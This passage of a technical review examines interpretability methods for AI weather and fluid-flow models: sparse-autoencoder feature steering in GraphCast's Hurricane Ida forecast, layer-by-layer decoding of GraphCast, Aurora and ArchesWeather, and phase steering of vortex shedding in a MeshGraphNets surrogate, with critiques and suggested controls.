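The forecast for Hurricane Ida started at 12:00 UTC on 28 August 2021, when the storm was about to intensify rapidly to Category 4. MacMillan and Ouellette used seven values of $\gamma$: −0.5, −0.1, −0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. They ran each forecast for ten days, or 40 steps, and applied the change at layer 8 at every step.

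Ida's winds grew stronger and its central pressure fell as $\gamma$ increased. At all settings except the highest, the storm still took roughly the same path and died down after landfall. The other cyclones tested reportedly responded similarly.

At $\gamma = 0.5$, the storm grew out of control and became physically impossible. Runaway growth is plausible in this experiment because the added vector is proportional to the feature's activation, so a stronger storm is strengthened more, and each forecast is the input for the next step. If each step raised the activation by 5%, the activation would be about seven times as high after 40 steps.

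### Physical balance

MacMillan and Ouellette tested the modified forecasts against three physical relations, because a stronger storm may be unrealistic. Hydrostatic balance links the vertical change in pressure to the weight of the air. Conservation of mass requires air that flows together horizontally to leave vertically. These two relations held approximately for moderate values of $\gamma$. Neither is exact in ERA5 itself, and hydrostatic balance ignores vertical acceleration, which can be significant near a hurricane.

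The third relation is specific to rotating storms. Around the eye, the inward force from the pressure gradient roughly balances the outward forces on the circling air:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{v^2}{r} + f v.$$

$Z$ is the height of a surface of constant pressure, $r$ the distance from the eye, $v$ the speed of the circling wind, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, and $f$ a constant that depends on latitude and reflects the Earth's rotation.

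An intervention that magnified the whole storm by 10% would fail this test. For a wind of 50 m/s at 50 km from the eye, at about 29 degrees north, where $f$ is 0.00007 per second, the right-hand side is 0.05 + 0.0035 = 0.0535 m/s². If the wind rises by 10% to 55 m/s, the right-hand side becomes 0.0605 + 0.0039 = 0.0644 m/s², so the pressure gradient must grow by 20%. In the modified forecasts with moderate $\gamma$, the wind that MacMillan and Ouellette calculated from the pressure gradient closely matched the wind in the forecast.

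They offer two explanations for this and leave the choice to future research. Feature 3243 may represent a cyclone as a whole, with its winds and pressure in the right proportion. Alternatively, later layers may compensate for the change, as researchers have observed in language models. GraphCast has eight more layers after the intervention, and it was trained on 39 years of weather in which wind and pressure nearly always balance. Those layers could turn almost any disturbance of a storm into a balanced one, in which case the balance would be weak evidence about what the feature represents. One could distinguish between the explanations by adding random vectors of the same size at the same nodes. If the storm changes and stays balanced, the later layers are responsible for the balance.

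### Cause without a complete explanation

Changing feature 3243 caused the differences in Ida's forecast strength, since GraphCast's weights and the starting weather were the same in every run.

But the effect does not establish that the feature represents cyclones, because strengthening a feature for something cyclones contain, such as rotation, would strengthen a storm too. *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* found that amplifying two other kinds of GraphCast feature, one associated with convection and one with rotation in the lower atmosphere, strengthened seven storms in the forecasts and brought their pressure closer to ERA5. The median reduction in error was 51% for the convection feature and 42% for the rotation feature.

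Those reductions are for the amplification that worked best for each storm, which a forecaster could only know afterwards. Part of them may also come from correcting a general bias. Lam and colleagues found that GraphCast smooths its forecasts when the outcome is uncertain. Smoothing makes the centre of a cyclone too shallow, so any feature that deepens storms could reduce the error, whatever it represents.

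The Ida experiment also does not show that GraphCast needs feature 3243. The experiment at most halved the feature, with $\gamma = -0.5$. Setting $\gamma$ to −1 would remove it. The storm would probably survive in the forecast, because several features carry part of the cyclone signal in the repeated SAEs. It would then have to depend on other features or on the part of the embedding that the SAE does not reconstruct. MacMillan and Ouellette describe the feature as a building block for future work on circuits. They have not traced how the first eight layers compute it from the input, or how the last eight turn it into wind and pressure.

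## Decoding GraphCast's forecast at every layer

GraphCast's decoder turns mesh embeddings into weather maps, but it normally receives only the embeddings from the last of the 16 processor layers. In *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) also gave it the embeddings from every earlier layer. The decoder turns each intermediate state into a full six-hour forecast in ordinary units, which researchers can compare with the real weather. This method measures how much of the forecast is in place at each layer, which MacMillan and Ouellette did not know when they chose layer 8. It doesn't find individual features, as Beylich and colleagues acknowledge in workshop slides.

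The idea comes from the "logit lens" for language models, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A language model's final step turns its last layer's embedding into a probability for every possible next word. The logit lens applies that step to embeddings from earlier layers. In GPT-2, the resulting predictions approach the model's final prediction layer by layer.

### Why direct decoding fails

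In a network with residual updates, a node's final embedding is its embedding after layer $i$ plus everything the remaining layers add:

$$h_v^{16} = h_v^{i} + \sum_{j=i+1}^{16} F_j.$$

$F_j$ is the update from layer $j$. Direct decoding leaves out the whole sum, which causes two problems. If the updates don't average to zero, the earlier embedding lacks a constant that the decoder relies on. The network may also store the same property along different directions at different depths. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) call this representational drift in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*.

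They found that both problems can be severe. At most layers of the language model GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens's average word probabilities differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the difference between a small and a large model of another family was 0.0068 bits. In two other models, the lens's top guess at more than half of the layers was often the input word itself.

Their remedy, the tuned lens, corrects each layer with a translator, which is a trained matrix plus a constant. Suppose the last layer always stores a temperature change $T$ as $T + 3$ in neuron 1, so the decoder reads neuron 1 and subtracts 3. An earlier layer has 0 in neuron 1 and stores $T$ in neuron 2, so decoding it directly returns −3 whatever $T$ is. If the matrix swaps the two neurons, the decoder returns $T - 3$. If the constant then adds 3 to neuron 1, the decoder returns $T$.

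Beylich and colleagues use the same form for GraphCast:

$$\hat{X}_i = \mathrm{dec}\big(W_i h^i + b_i\big), \qquad i = 0, \dots, 16.$$

State 0 is the encoder's output, and states 1 to 16 are the outputs of the processor layers. The last state needs no correction, so there are only 16 translators to train for the 17 states. Each translator applies the same $W_i$ and $b_i$ to every mesh node separately, so it has 512 × 512 + 512 = 262,656 parameters. It can't move information between nodes, so it leaves their receptive fields unchanged.

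The training target is the same node's final embedding, $h_v^{16}$, not the observed weather. Training minimises the mean squared difference between this target and $W_i h_v^i + b_i$. The data come from 1,462 six-hour forecasts for 2020, with 1,170 for training and 292 for validation. Each matrix starts as the identity, which leaves the embedding unchanged. Most of the improvement came within 4 to 7 passes through the data.

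Belrose and colleagues instead trained their translators to match the model's final output. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025), which compares ways of connecting parts of different networks, finds that matching outputs can be too forgiving because the connecting map can exploit irregularities in the later layers. It also finds that matching embeddings can be too strict because this penalises even differences that the later layers ignore. GraphCast's translators match embeddings, so an early forecast may be poor partly because its translator fitted directions the decoder hardly uses.

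To measure drift, Beylich and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of the embeddings at different layers. Without translators, the similarity fell gradually with the distance between layers. Adding translators made it much higher, and they conclude that most of the drift is a change of basis. The measure is too lenient to establish this because it ignores the overall size of the matrices. A translator that recovered only half of the variance, equally in every direction, would score perfectly. They also caution that a few high-variance directions can dominate the measure.

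### Error by layer and variable

Beylich and colleagues decoded 48 forecasts, four from the 10th of each month in 2020. Direct decoding had a much higher loss than translated decoding at every depth before the last. Its maps also contained traces of the mesh and impossibly large values, especially in the early layers. With translators, the loss fell roughly linearly with every added layer, although the first layers reduced it somewhat more than the last ones.

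They also calculated a relative error for each variable:

$$\mathrm{RE}_i = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(\hat{X}_i,\, X^{t+1})}{\mathrm{MSE}(X^t,\, X^{t+1})}.$$

$X^t$ is the current weather and $X^{t+1}$ is the weather six hours later, so the denominator is the error of forecasting no change. When every processor layer was bypassed, the relative error was about 30–70% for most variables. Because these errors are squared, the typical miss was about 55–84% as large as the no-change forecast's. The encoder and decoder together reduced the error more than any single processor layer did.

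Predictions of different variables improved at different depths. Sea-level pressure and the geopotential at 500 hPa, which measures the height of a pressure surface in the middle of the atmosphere, were initially predicted much better than specific humidity and improved quickly in the first layers. Specific humidity improved most in the last layers. Temperature two metres above the ground was the best-predicted variable at state 0. Beylich and colleagues suggest this is because GraphCast receives incoming sunlight as an input, which helps it predict the daily cycle.

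The 48 forecasts come from the same year as the translators' training data, and most of them were probably part of it. With about 48 million training embeddings for 262,656 parameters, memorisation is unlikely to explain much, but forecasts from a different year would have been a cleaner test.

### The forecast with all processor layers bypassed

At state 0, the mesh nodes have not yet exchanged information, and each has data only from nearby grid points. The maps still resemble the full forecast over the whole globe. Beylich and colleagues compared the changes predicted with and without the processor and found an average correlation of 0.82 for geopotential and 0.94 for temperature near the ground.

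The geopotential maps show Rossby waves, the large meanders in mid-latitude winds, downstream of their positions in the input. The maps also show a twice-daily atmospheric tide. An earlier example in LMU Munich's *Improved interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2025) shows plausible changes along a Rossby wave in the Southern Hemisphere.

A graph neural network can produce a coherent global map without global communication, because local data are often enough to predict how a wave will move. Suppose a pressure surface rises towards the west by 100 metres per 1,000 km, and the pattern moves east at 36 km/h. In six hours it travels 216 km, so the surface at a fixed point rises by about 22 metres. A node can estimate the slope and speed from nearby points at the two input times. If every node predicts its own change this way, the combined predictions show the wave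 moving.

Beylich and colleagues conclude that the encoder's output is already a first prediction and not just a compressed version of the input. This conclusion depends on how much of that prediction comes from the translator.

### How much the translator supplies

Suppose the encoder only stored the temperatures at the two input times, $p$ and $t$, in two neurons, and the processor then calculated a forecast change of $0.8(t - p)$. A translator for state 0 would learn the weights −0.8 and 0.8 because they reproduce the final embedding. Decoding state 0 would then return the correct forecast, even though the encoder had not forecast anything.

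A translator could learn the average daily cycle in a similar way. The embeddings can encode each node's position and the time of day, from which an affine map can predict some of the usual warming and cooling. This may partly explain the high correlation for temperature.

Belrose and colleagues argue that training on the model's own output, rather than true labels, doesn't reward a translator for learning more than the model has learned. But the model's final state includes the work of all its layers, so training does reward a translator at state 0 for predicting what the next 16 layers will compute.

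The decoder may also supply part of the early forecast. It receives the encoder's embeddings of the grid points as well as the mesh embeddings, and the grid embeddings bypass the processor. Giving the decoder the average final embedding at every mesh node would show how well it can forecast from the grid embeddings alone.

The most informative control for the translator would be an encoder with random weights. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proposes this approach for measuring unwanted learning when a trained map connects two networks. In GraphCast, this would mean running the weather data through an untrained encoder, fitting a translator from its output to the trained model's final embeddings, and decoding the result. If the relative error were again 30–70%, the early forecast would owe little to the encoder's training. If the error were much higher, the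 trained encoder would be contributing something that an affine map can't recover from an arbitrary encoding. Beylich and colleagues do not report such a control.

In a different check, Belrose and colleagues tested whether a translator relies on the same directions as the model. They found the directions with the most influence on the tuned lens, removed each from the model's embeddings and measured the change in the model's output. In one layer of the language model Pythia 410M, the directions' influence on the tuned lens and their influence on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89. This check would be worth repeating on GraphCast, but it can't distinguish embeddings that contain a forecast from embeddings that contain only the quantities needed to compute it. In the temperature example, removing $p$ or $t$ would change both the decoded and the final forecast, even though the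 encoder had only stored them.

Comparing the error between layers is more reliable than interpreting the error at any one layer. All the translators have the same form and size, so none is more powerful than another. If the error is lower at layer 9 than at layer 8, an affine map must be able to recover more of the final state from layer 9.

### From large to small scales

To see what each layer adds, Beylich and colleagues subtracted each decoded forecast from the next. They split the resulting maps into waves of different lengths and calculated the average wavenumber, weighted by power:

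$$\mathrm{centroid}_i = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, P_i(\ell)}{\sum_\ell P_i(\ell)}.$$

$P_i(\ell)$ is the power at wavenumber $\ell$, and a higher wavenumber means a smaller pattern. Half a wavelength is about 20,000 km divided by $\ell$. For geopotential, the centroid rose from 13 in the encoder–decoder step to 71 in the last layer, so the half-wavelength fell from about 1,500 km to 280 km. For the east–west wind ten metres above the ground, the centroid rose only from 50 to 69, and the half-wavelength fell from 400 km to 290 km.

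The corrections also became weaker. In an example over Europe and the North Atlantic, the largest geopotential corrections shrank from about 300 m²/s² in the first layers to about 40 m²/s² in the late ones, and the largest wind corrections shrank from 4.7 to 1.3 m/s. Wind changes along fronts south of Greenland and Iceland appeared in the first layers, and then several layers in turn strengthened them.

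GraphCast's earlier layers make larger-scale corrections than its later ones, even though the receptive field grows with depth. This is possible because its long mesh edges allow large-scale corrections from the first layer.

According to Beylich and colleagues, GraphCast corrects large scales first because most atmospheric variation is at those scales, so correcting them reduces the loss most. However, GraphCast's training loss depends on its final output, not on the intermediate forecasts, so it doesn't directly reward making the largest corrections first. In *The physics of AI weather models*, Craig, Selz and colleagues (2026) instead propose that the embeddings move towards the minimum of a learned quantity similar to free energy, with large-scale changes happening first. The observed order fits this hypothesis but could have other causes.

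The translators could exaggerate the pattern. A translator that minimises squared error pulls anything it can't predict towards the average, so it may leave out small details until late layers make them predictable. But in workshop slides, Craig and colleagues report measuring the characteristic scale in the latent space and finding the same progression in three versions of GraphCast. This is good evidence that the progression does not depend on decoding.

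### When small scales come into balance

Beylich and colleagues also tested whether the intermediate forecasts are physically consistent. Away from the equator, the large-scale wind is close to geostrophic balance, meaning that the pressure gradient and the effect of the Earth's rotation nearly cancel. One measure of imbalance is the ratio of the remaining wind to the geostrophic wind. Another is the ratio of divergence (the spreading of air) to vorticity (the rotation of air).

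They calculated both ratios at 500 hPa, separating large and small scales at wavenumber 20, a half-wavelength of about 1,000 km. At large scales, the ratios were 0.2 or less from the earliest layers. At small scales, both fell by about 30% through the processor. The wind ratio ended near its ERA5 value, and the divergence ratio ended below its own. Small scales therefore come into balance gradually rather than at a single layer.

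The early balance at large scales is weak evidence about GraphCast's internal physics. The model adds its predicted change to the current weather, which is already balanced, so even a forecast of no change would look balanced. The small-scale result is more informative because the imbalance there would have to come from the predicted change. The wind ratio fell by 30% to roughly the ERA5 value, so it must have started about 40% above that value. The earliest decoded forecasts therefore seem to add unbalanced wind that the later layers remove, although translator errors may account for some of the imbalance.

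This makes it more plausible that layers 9 to 16 rebalanced the altered storm in the Hurricane Ida experiment, since a hurricane is mostly a small-scale feature in this analysis.

### Patterns shared with transformers

Beylich and colleagues applied the same method to ArchesWeather and Microsoft's Aurora, two models that use attention instead of message passing. In this table, "bypassed" means that the state went from the encoder to the decoder through a translator.

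| | GraphCast | Aurora | ArchesWeather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor layers | 16 | 48 | 32 |
| Relative error with all layers bypassed, most variables | 30–70% | 50–85% | 60–80% |
| Correlation with full forecast: geopotential | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Correlation with full forecast: temperature near the ground | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Centroid, first to last step: geopotential | 13 to 71 | 27 to 107 | 12 to 25 |
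| Centroid, first to last step: wind near the ground | 50 to 69 | 72 to 357 | 18 to 37 |

ArchesWeather forecasts 24 hours ahead on a much coarser grid, so its values are not directly comparable with the others. But in all three models, the forecast improves at almost every layer, the encoder and decoder account for a large share of the improvement, and the corrections move from large to small scales. These patterns are not specific to GNNs.

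The smoothness of the progression depends on the architecture. Aurora and ArchesWeather change resolution partway through, and their error drops most at the start of each new stage. GraphCast keeps the same mesh and embedding size throughout, so its processor has no such stages.

### Exploring the embeddings by region

Decoded maps show what the forecast contains at a given layer, but not which directions in the embedding space produce it. Tempest and colleagues built their open-source tool to look for those directions. A user picks a forecast and a circular region with an interesting weather pattern. The tool finds the neurons most active there and maps their activations across the globe.

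The tool can also use cosine similarity to compare the embedding at one randomly chosen node in the region with those at all other nodes, based on either all 512 neurons or only the most active ones. It can also run principal component analysis, fitting the components to the region and then projecting every node on Earth onto them.

The case studies use the smaller GraphCast, which has 10,242 mesh nodes. In the March 2016 example of the North American trough, the first component had a pair of opposite activations at each trough, negative to the west and positive to the east. The same alternating pattern continued around the northern middle latitudes. A day later, the low pressure south of Greenland had moved east, and the pair there had moved with it. A trough in June 2017 had a similar pair with the opposite tilt, but the pattern elsewhere was less clear.

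In the Sahel example, the first component changed with humidity between dates. On a June day, moist air and strong activation both covered Nigeria up to its northern border. On a December day, both reached only about halfway up the country. The match between activation and humidity weakened towards latitudes of around 50 degrees.

Cosine similarity was less dependable. It produced no obvious pattern when started from the North American trough, and when started from a region in the North Atlantic, it revealed the waves but not the trough.

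These results are useful for forming hypotheses, as Tempest and colleagues intend, but they are based on little data. The circle around the American trough contains only about 310 mesh nodes, fewer than the 512 neurons, and the smaller circle in the June 2017 example contains about 120. Neighbouring nodes are also similar, so a different region or day could change the directions.

Repeated sampling could test how stable the components are. *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (2026) did this for Aurora with 1,000 random resamples. For storms, the first component had an average cosine similarity of 0.975 across resamples, but the third had only 0.650. For seasons, all three scored at least 0.977. Tempest and colleagues do not report this check for GraphCast, so its components, especially the later ones, deserve caution.

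They also compared neurons 464, 360 and 30 at layers 4 and 16 and saw only very small differences. They suggest that large-scale features may be in place by layer 4, which agrees with the decoded forecasts. However, they had applied the translator to layer 4, so their "neuron 464" at that layer is a combination of up to 512 neurons, fitted to resemble neuron 464 at layer 16. The similarity shows that layer 4 can be used to predict the pattern at layer 16, but not that the same neuron responds to the same thing at both depths.

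### Choosing a layer in GraphCast

The best layer to examine depends on the weather feature. For Rossby waves and large pressure systems, the first few layers should be enough. Humidity and structures a few hundred kilometres across are more likely to need later layers. Atmospheric rivers share traits with both groups, since they are long but narrow and carry moisture, so training SAEs beyond layer 8 would be worthwhile for them.

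Layer 8 is a reasonable compromise, but the decoded forecasts show nothing special about it. The loss falls roughly in a straight line, so about half of the processor's improvement comes after layer 8, and layers 7 and 9 should be much the same. This fits MacMillan and Ouellette's cyclone features, which shift gradually from the current position towards the forecast one.

A layer that decodes into a good forecast may not have the clearest features. A feature for desert heating, for example, could be easy to identify in layer 2 but merge with others by layer 12, while the forecast keeps improving. Scoring SAE features against the same weather events at every layer would test this.

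Translators could also make the Hurricane Ida experiment more informative. A researcher could strengthen the cyclone feature at layer 8 and decode that layer without running layers 9 to 16. If wind and pressure changed out of proportion, the balance in the full forecast would probably come from the later layers. A balanced result would be harder to interpret, because the translator is trained to predict final states with balanced wind and pressure and could introduce the balance itself.

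## Sparse features in fluid-flow simulators and their use for steering

In the Hurricane Ida experiment, GraphCast's later layers could still rebalance the altered storm. In two studies of a fluid-flow simulator, researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory instead trained SAEs on the embeddings after the last message-passing layer, where only the decoder remains. They first compared the features with vortices in the flow, and later used them to shift the flow's timing.

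### A simulator on a mesh

Engineers simulate a fluid by dividing space into a mesh of small cells and solving the equations of motion at every time step, which is accurate but slow. A surrogate is a network that learns to imitate the results. *Learning Mesh-Based Simulation with Graph Networks* (Pfaff, Fortunato and colleagues, 2020) introduced MeshGraphNets, the surrogate used in both studies.

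The mesh points are the nodes of the graph, and the lines between them are its edges. Each node's input is the local momentum of the fluid and a code for the node's type (fluid, wall, inflow or outflow). Each edge's input is the displacement between its two ends. An encoder turns these into embeddings of 128 numbers, and message-passing layers with residual updates revise them. The decoder is a small network that reads one node at a time and predicts how much the momentum $w_v$ will change:

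$$w_v^{t+1} = w_v^t + \mathrm{dec}(h_v^L).$$

As in GraphCast, the result is the input for the next step.

Both studies use the CylinderFlow dataset, in which water flows past a cylinder in two dimensions. Once the flow settles into a regular cycle, vortices break away from alternate sides of the cylinder and drift downstream. The dataset has 1,000 training, 100 validation and 100 test simulations, with cylinders of different sizes and positions. Each simulation has 600 steps of 0.01 seconds, and the meshes have 1,885 nodes on average. Pfaff and colleagues' network took 21 milliseconds per step, compared with 820 for the conventional solver. Its error grew from 0.0023 after one step to 0.041 over whole simulations. The network had 15 message-passing layers. The Livermore researchers used nine, although they say they used the original settings.

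### Matching features to vortices

Hu and Liu (2025) trained the first of these SAEs in *Interpreting CFD Surrogates through Sparse Autoencoders* (CFD stands for computational fluid dynamics). The SAE's dictionary has 1,024 features, eight times the size of the embedding. The SAE uses a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, the older design that Gao and colleagues replaced with TopK.

To decide which features to examine, the researchers ranked them by variance, average activation, or entropy, which is high when a feature's activations spread over many values. They then added up the top features' activations at each node and marked the nodes with the highest totals. The top 20 nodes lay on the cylinder's surface. The top 85 also covered the inlet, outlet and walls, and the top 300 filled the wake.

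Hu and Liu interpret this order as a physical hierarchy. The network receives each node's type as an input, so a simpler explanation for the first 85 nodes is that some features may just encode that type, much like GraphCast's grid-locked features.

The more specific vortex test counts how many of the marked nodes are among the 10% with the highest vorticity, which measures how fast the fluid rotates locally. Hu and Liu compared the SAE with choosing nodes by the length of the embedding vector, by its length along the first few principal components, and at random.

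| How the nodes were ranked | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, features with highest variance | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| SAE, features with highest average activation | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| SAE, features with highest entropy | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Length of the embedding | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Principal components | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Random | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The paper concludes that SAEs consistently beat the other methods, but the entropy version only ties with the length of the embedding, which requires no dictionary. The best SAE versions have a real but small lead. The ratio of recall to precision implies that each method marked about 7.4% of the nodes, or 140 on an average mesh. About 98 of the nodes marked by the SAE were in the high-vorticity area, compared with about 90 for the embedding length.

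The test also provides little evidence about single features because it adds many of them together. Hu and Liu map three features that are active in different parts of the flow, but they don't score any feature against vorticity. Fitting a one-feature probe to each feature, as MacMillan and Ouellette did for cyclones, would show whether the dictionary contains a vortex feature or the wake activates many features at once.

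### The last layer and the test data

A clear advantage of steering at the last layer is that, within a single step, changing a feature at a node affects only that node's prediction. The decoder predicts each node's output from that node's embedding alone, and no later layer can undo the change or spread it to other nodes.

The disadvantage is that features there may describe the output rather than how the network computes it. In *PhysSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) discuss an extreme case, in which they trained SAEs on graph-free physics-informed networks that take a position and a time and return the solution of an equation at that point. The output is a linear function of the last layer, so any quantity computed from the output will correlate with that layer, whatever the network has learned. They compare features with independently calculated solutions instead, but this helps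 less the more accurate the network is, because its output then nearly matches the true solution.

A similar problem applies to MeshGraphNets, although its decoder is not linear. The last embedding has to determine how much the velocity at a node will change, and in a steady stream the velocity changes most where vortices pass. The embeddings in the wake must therefore stand out even if the network has no specific representation of vortices. This would explain why the length of the embedding does so well. Repeating the test at all nine layers, and on an untrained network, would show where the vortex information first appears and how much of it comes from training.

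Hu and Liu collected their embeddings from the test simulations. This is a sensible choice because the surrogate was not trained on these flows, and its embeddings of training flows may look tidier than those it produces in use. However, the vortex scores also come from test simulations, so they don't show whether the dictionary works for a cylinder that the SAE was not trained on. Memorisation is unlikely to be a problem, because the SAE has about 263,000 parameters and the 100 test simulations can supply up to 113 million embeddings. Training the SAE on 80 of the simulations and scoring it on the other 20 would have shown whether the dictionary works for new cylinders, with little extra work.

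### Phase error

*Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization* (2026) addresses a timing error that surrogates develop in long forecasts. The vortices have the right shape and spacing but arrive too early or too late.

Suppose the velocity at some point in the wake follows $\cos(2\pi t/24)$, which repeats every 24 frames, and the forecast is the same wave eight frames late. Eight frames is a third of a cycle, or 120 degrees. The mean squared error between two such waves is $1 - \cos\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the phase difference, so the error here is 1.5. A constant forecast of zero has an error of 0.5. So a forecast that is wrong only in its timing can have three times the error of one that contains no vortices.

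No constant change to a single oscillating number can fix this. If the number is 0 at some moment, the wave could be rising or falling, and the correction has to go in opposite directions in the two cases. Two numbers a quarter of a cycle apart are enough. Take the pair $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the current position in the cycle. Rotating it by an angle $\varphi$ gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos\varphi & -\sin\varphi\\ \sin\varphi & \cos\varphi\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta\\ \sin\theta\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}\cos(\theta+\varphi)\\ \sin(\theta+\varphi)\end{pmatrix},$$

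which is the same oscillation, further along. With $\varphi = 120°$, the pair (1, 0) becomes (−0.5, 0.87), its value eight frames later.

### Choosing and rotating the features

The Livermore researchers looked for pairs like this among the SAE's 1,024 features and rotated them without changing the network's weights. The procedure covers about 120 frames of a forecast, starting after the vortices become regular.

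1. Average each feature over all nodes, which leaves one curve over time. A Hilbert transform, a standard tool of signal analysis, then estimates where in its cycle the curve is at each frame.
2. Keep pairs of features that oscillate strongly, at nearly the same frequency and about a quarter of a cycle apart. Rank them by how stable this difference is, how strong they are, how much they contribute to the embedding and how well their locations overlap, and take the best four to eight pairs.
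3. Compress each feature's activations into eight spatial patterns, each with a strength that varies over time.
4. Rotate the strengths of each pair by an angle that can change slowly during the forecast. Eight numbers per pair describe this angle: a slope, an offset and the weights of six slow cosine waves.
5. Convert the features back into embeddings, let the decoder produce velocities, and adjust the numbers until the velocities are as close as possible to a target.

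One of the pairs was 89 degrees out of phase, almost exactly a quarter of a cycle. In another, the two strengths formed an ellipse when plotted against each other, which the researchers think makes a clean shift possible. Strictly, though, a rotation is a pure time shift only if the path is a circle. If one feature swings twice as far as the other, rotating the pair by 90 degrees gives the larger swing to the wrong feature.

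The target was the surrogate's own forecast, shifted by eight frames. This allowed a controlled test, but the experiment did not correct any real drift. Reading the forecast eight frames further on would have matched the target perfectly. In practice, the target would be sensor readings, and the error would vary over time.

### Which basis steered best

The researchers ran the same procedure on three representations: the SAE's features, 128 principal components (PCA) and the 128 raw neurons. They also tried three static changes to ten SAE features, namely multiplying each by a constant, adding a constant or fixing it at a constant. The main measure is the share of the original squared error that steering removes:

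$$\mathrm{frac} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(\text{steered}, \text{target})}{\mathrm{MSE}(\text{unsteered}, \text{target})}.$$

The normalised error (nRMSE) is the root-mean-square error divided by the root-mean-square size of the target.

| Method | Error removed | Error removed in the wake | nRMSE | Correlation with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, SAE | 26.1% | 35.0% | 0.993 | 0.468 |
| Rotation, PCA | 16.0% | 21.0% | 1.058 | 0.367 |
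| Rotation, raw neurons | 4.1% | 7.5% | 1.131 | 0.359 |
| Adding a constant | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.154 | 0.338 |
| Multiplying by a constant | −118.6% | −81.4% | 1.707 | 0.133 |
| Fixing at a constant | −494.1% | −149.6% | 2.814 | 0.056 |

The SAE performs best on every measure. The researchers acknowledge that they picked the best of 15 settings for each representation using the same simulation they report results for. This can't explain the ranking, though, because even the SAE's worst setting removed 21.3% of the error, more than PCA's best.

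The size of the effect is less impressive. The SAE, PCA and the raw neurons all brought the forecast closer to the target, as their positive percentages show. The researchers credit only the SAE with this because they treat an nRMSE below 1 as the sign of improvement. But 1 is the score of a field of zeros, whose error is the target itself. Zero presumably means the average flow here, since errors this large would be implausible for uncentred velocities in a steady stream. A field of zeros would remove 24.9% of the error, almost as much as the SAE and more than PCA. As with the single wave, a method can score well by weakening the vortices instead of moving them.

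The correlation helps to separate the two. If both fields average zero, then

$$\mathrm{nRMSE}^2 = 1 + s^2 - 2s\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation and $s$ is the size of the steered field relative to the target. For the unsteered forecast, this gives $s \approx 1.01$, as it should, because the target is the same forecast at another time. It gives about 0.92 for the SAE and 0.87 for PCA. Shrinking the unsteered forecast by those amounts, without touching its timing, would remove about 8% and 12% of the error. So weakening the flow could account for a third of the SAE's improvement and three quarters of PCA's. This is a rough estimate, since the published correlation covers both velocity components and the nRMSE only one. Still, it suggests that the SAE did shift the vortices, though by much less than the full eight frames, and that PCA hardly did.

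The static methods were weak baselines. The researchers optimised the multiplication factors, but a factor of 1 would have left the forecast unchanged and scored 0%, so a result of −118.6% means that the optimisation either went wrong or targeted something other than this score. A constant change also can't move a regular cycle forward in time, so the failure of these methods here doesn't show that they fail in fluid dynamics generally.

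In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) had more success with a fixed change to the activations of Walrus, a transformer trained on many kinds of physical simulation. They averaged the activations before the decoder separately for flows with and without vortices, and used the difference as a direction. Adding it created vortices in a smooth flow, and subtracting it removed them from a turbulent-looking one. A direction for speed, computed the same way from fast and slow versions of a simulation, made a vortex form earlier or later. The result shows that steering a flow doesn't always require a sparse dictionary or rotations, although changing when a vortex first forms differs from shifting a cycle that is already running. Fear and colleagues leave open whether Walrus simulates altered physics or only makes the output look more like the target.

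### The network's own units or a convenient basis

The Livermore researchers describe each SAE feature as "a distinct mechanism within the underlying model". They think the SAE steers best because it separates vortex shedding from the rest of the flow, whereas every principal component mixes the two. The evidence is that 87.6% of the features are zero at any given node and time, individual features are active in different places, and the same procedure works less well in the other two representations.

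Patil and colleagues found something similar in physics-informed networks. When they removed one feature, the change in the output was 1.2 to 4.2 times as concentrated as when they removed a principal component. Their comparison with other features from the same dictionary is inconclusive, because they interpret the sign of the difference in two opposite ways.

These results do not establish that the network itself uses the features as units. The raw neurons span the whole embedding space, so they can express any change that the SAE can. They did worse because the procedure allows rotations of only four to eight pairs, and expressing a phase shift takes more than a few pairs of neurons. The comparison therefore measures how compactly, and so how conveniently, each basis describes a phase shift.

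A pair a quarter of a cycle apart is also easier to find among the SAE's features, because 1,024 features form 523,776 possible pairs, compared with 8,128 for 128 neurons or components. The code is not very sparse either. About 87.6% of the features are zero, which leaves about 127 active at each node, nearly as many as the embedding has dimensions.

Results from other networks also support the more modest reading. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on language models while keeping part of each dictionary at or near its random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.73 on a test of targeted edits, and fully trained SAEs scored 0.72. A dictionary can therefore be good for steering even if training has barely changed its directions. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*,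 found that features from large SAEs often break down into combinations of features from smaller ones. They suggest choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

If features were the network's own units, SAEs trained with different random seeds should also find the same ones. Patil and colleagues matched the features of such SAEs as closely as possible and got an average cosine similarity of only 0.33 to 0.37. The best match for a given direction among 512 random directions in 128 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.27 by chance. Individual features can be more stable than this average, as the cyclone feature was in GraphCast, but the Livermore researchers do not report steering results for more than one SAE.

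The most useful control would be to repeat the steering procedure with a random dictionary of 1,024 features. If the random dictionary removed about as much error as the trained SAE, the advantage would come from having many sparse features to choose from. If it removed much less, the trained directions would matter, and the next step would be to rotate the same kind of pairs several layers earlier, where the rest of the network has to propagate the shifted oscillation.

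## Tracing a shortest-path computation through a whole network

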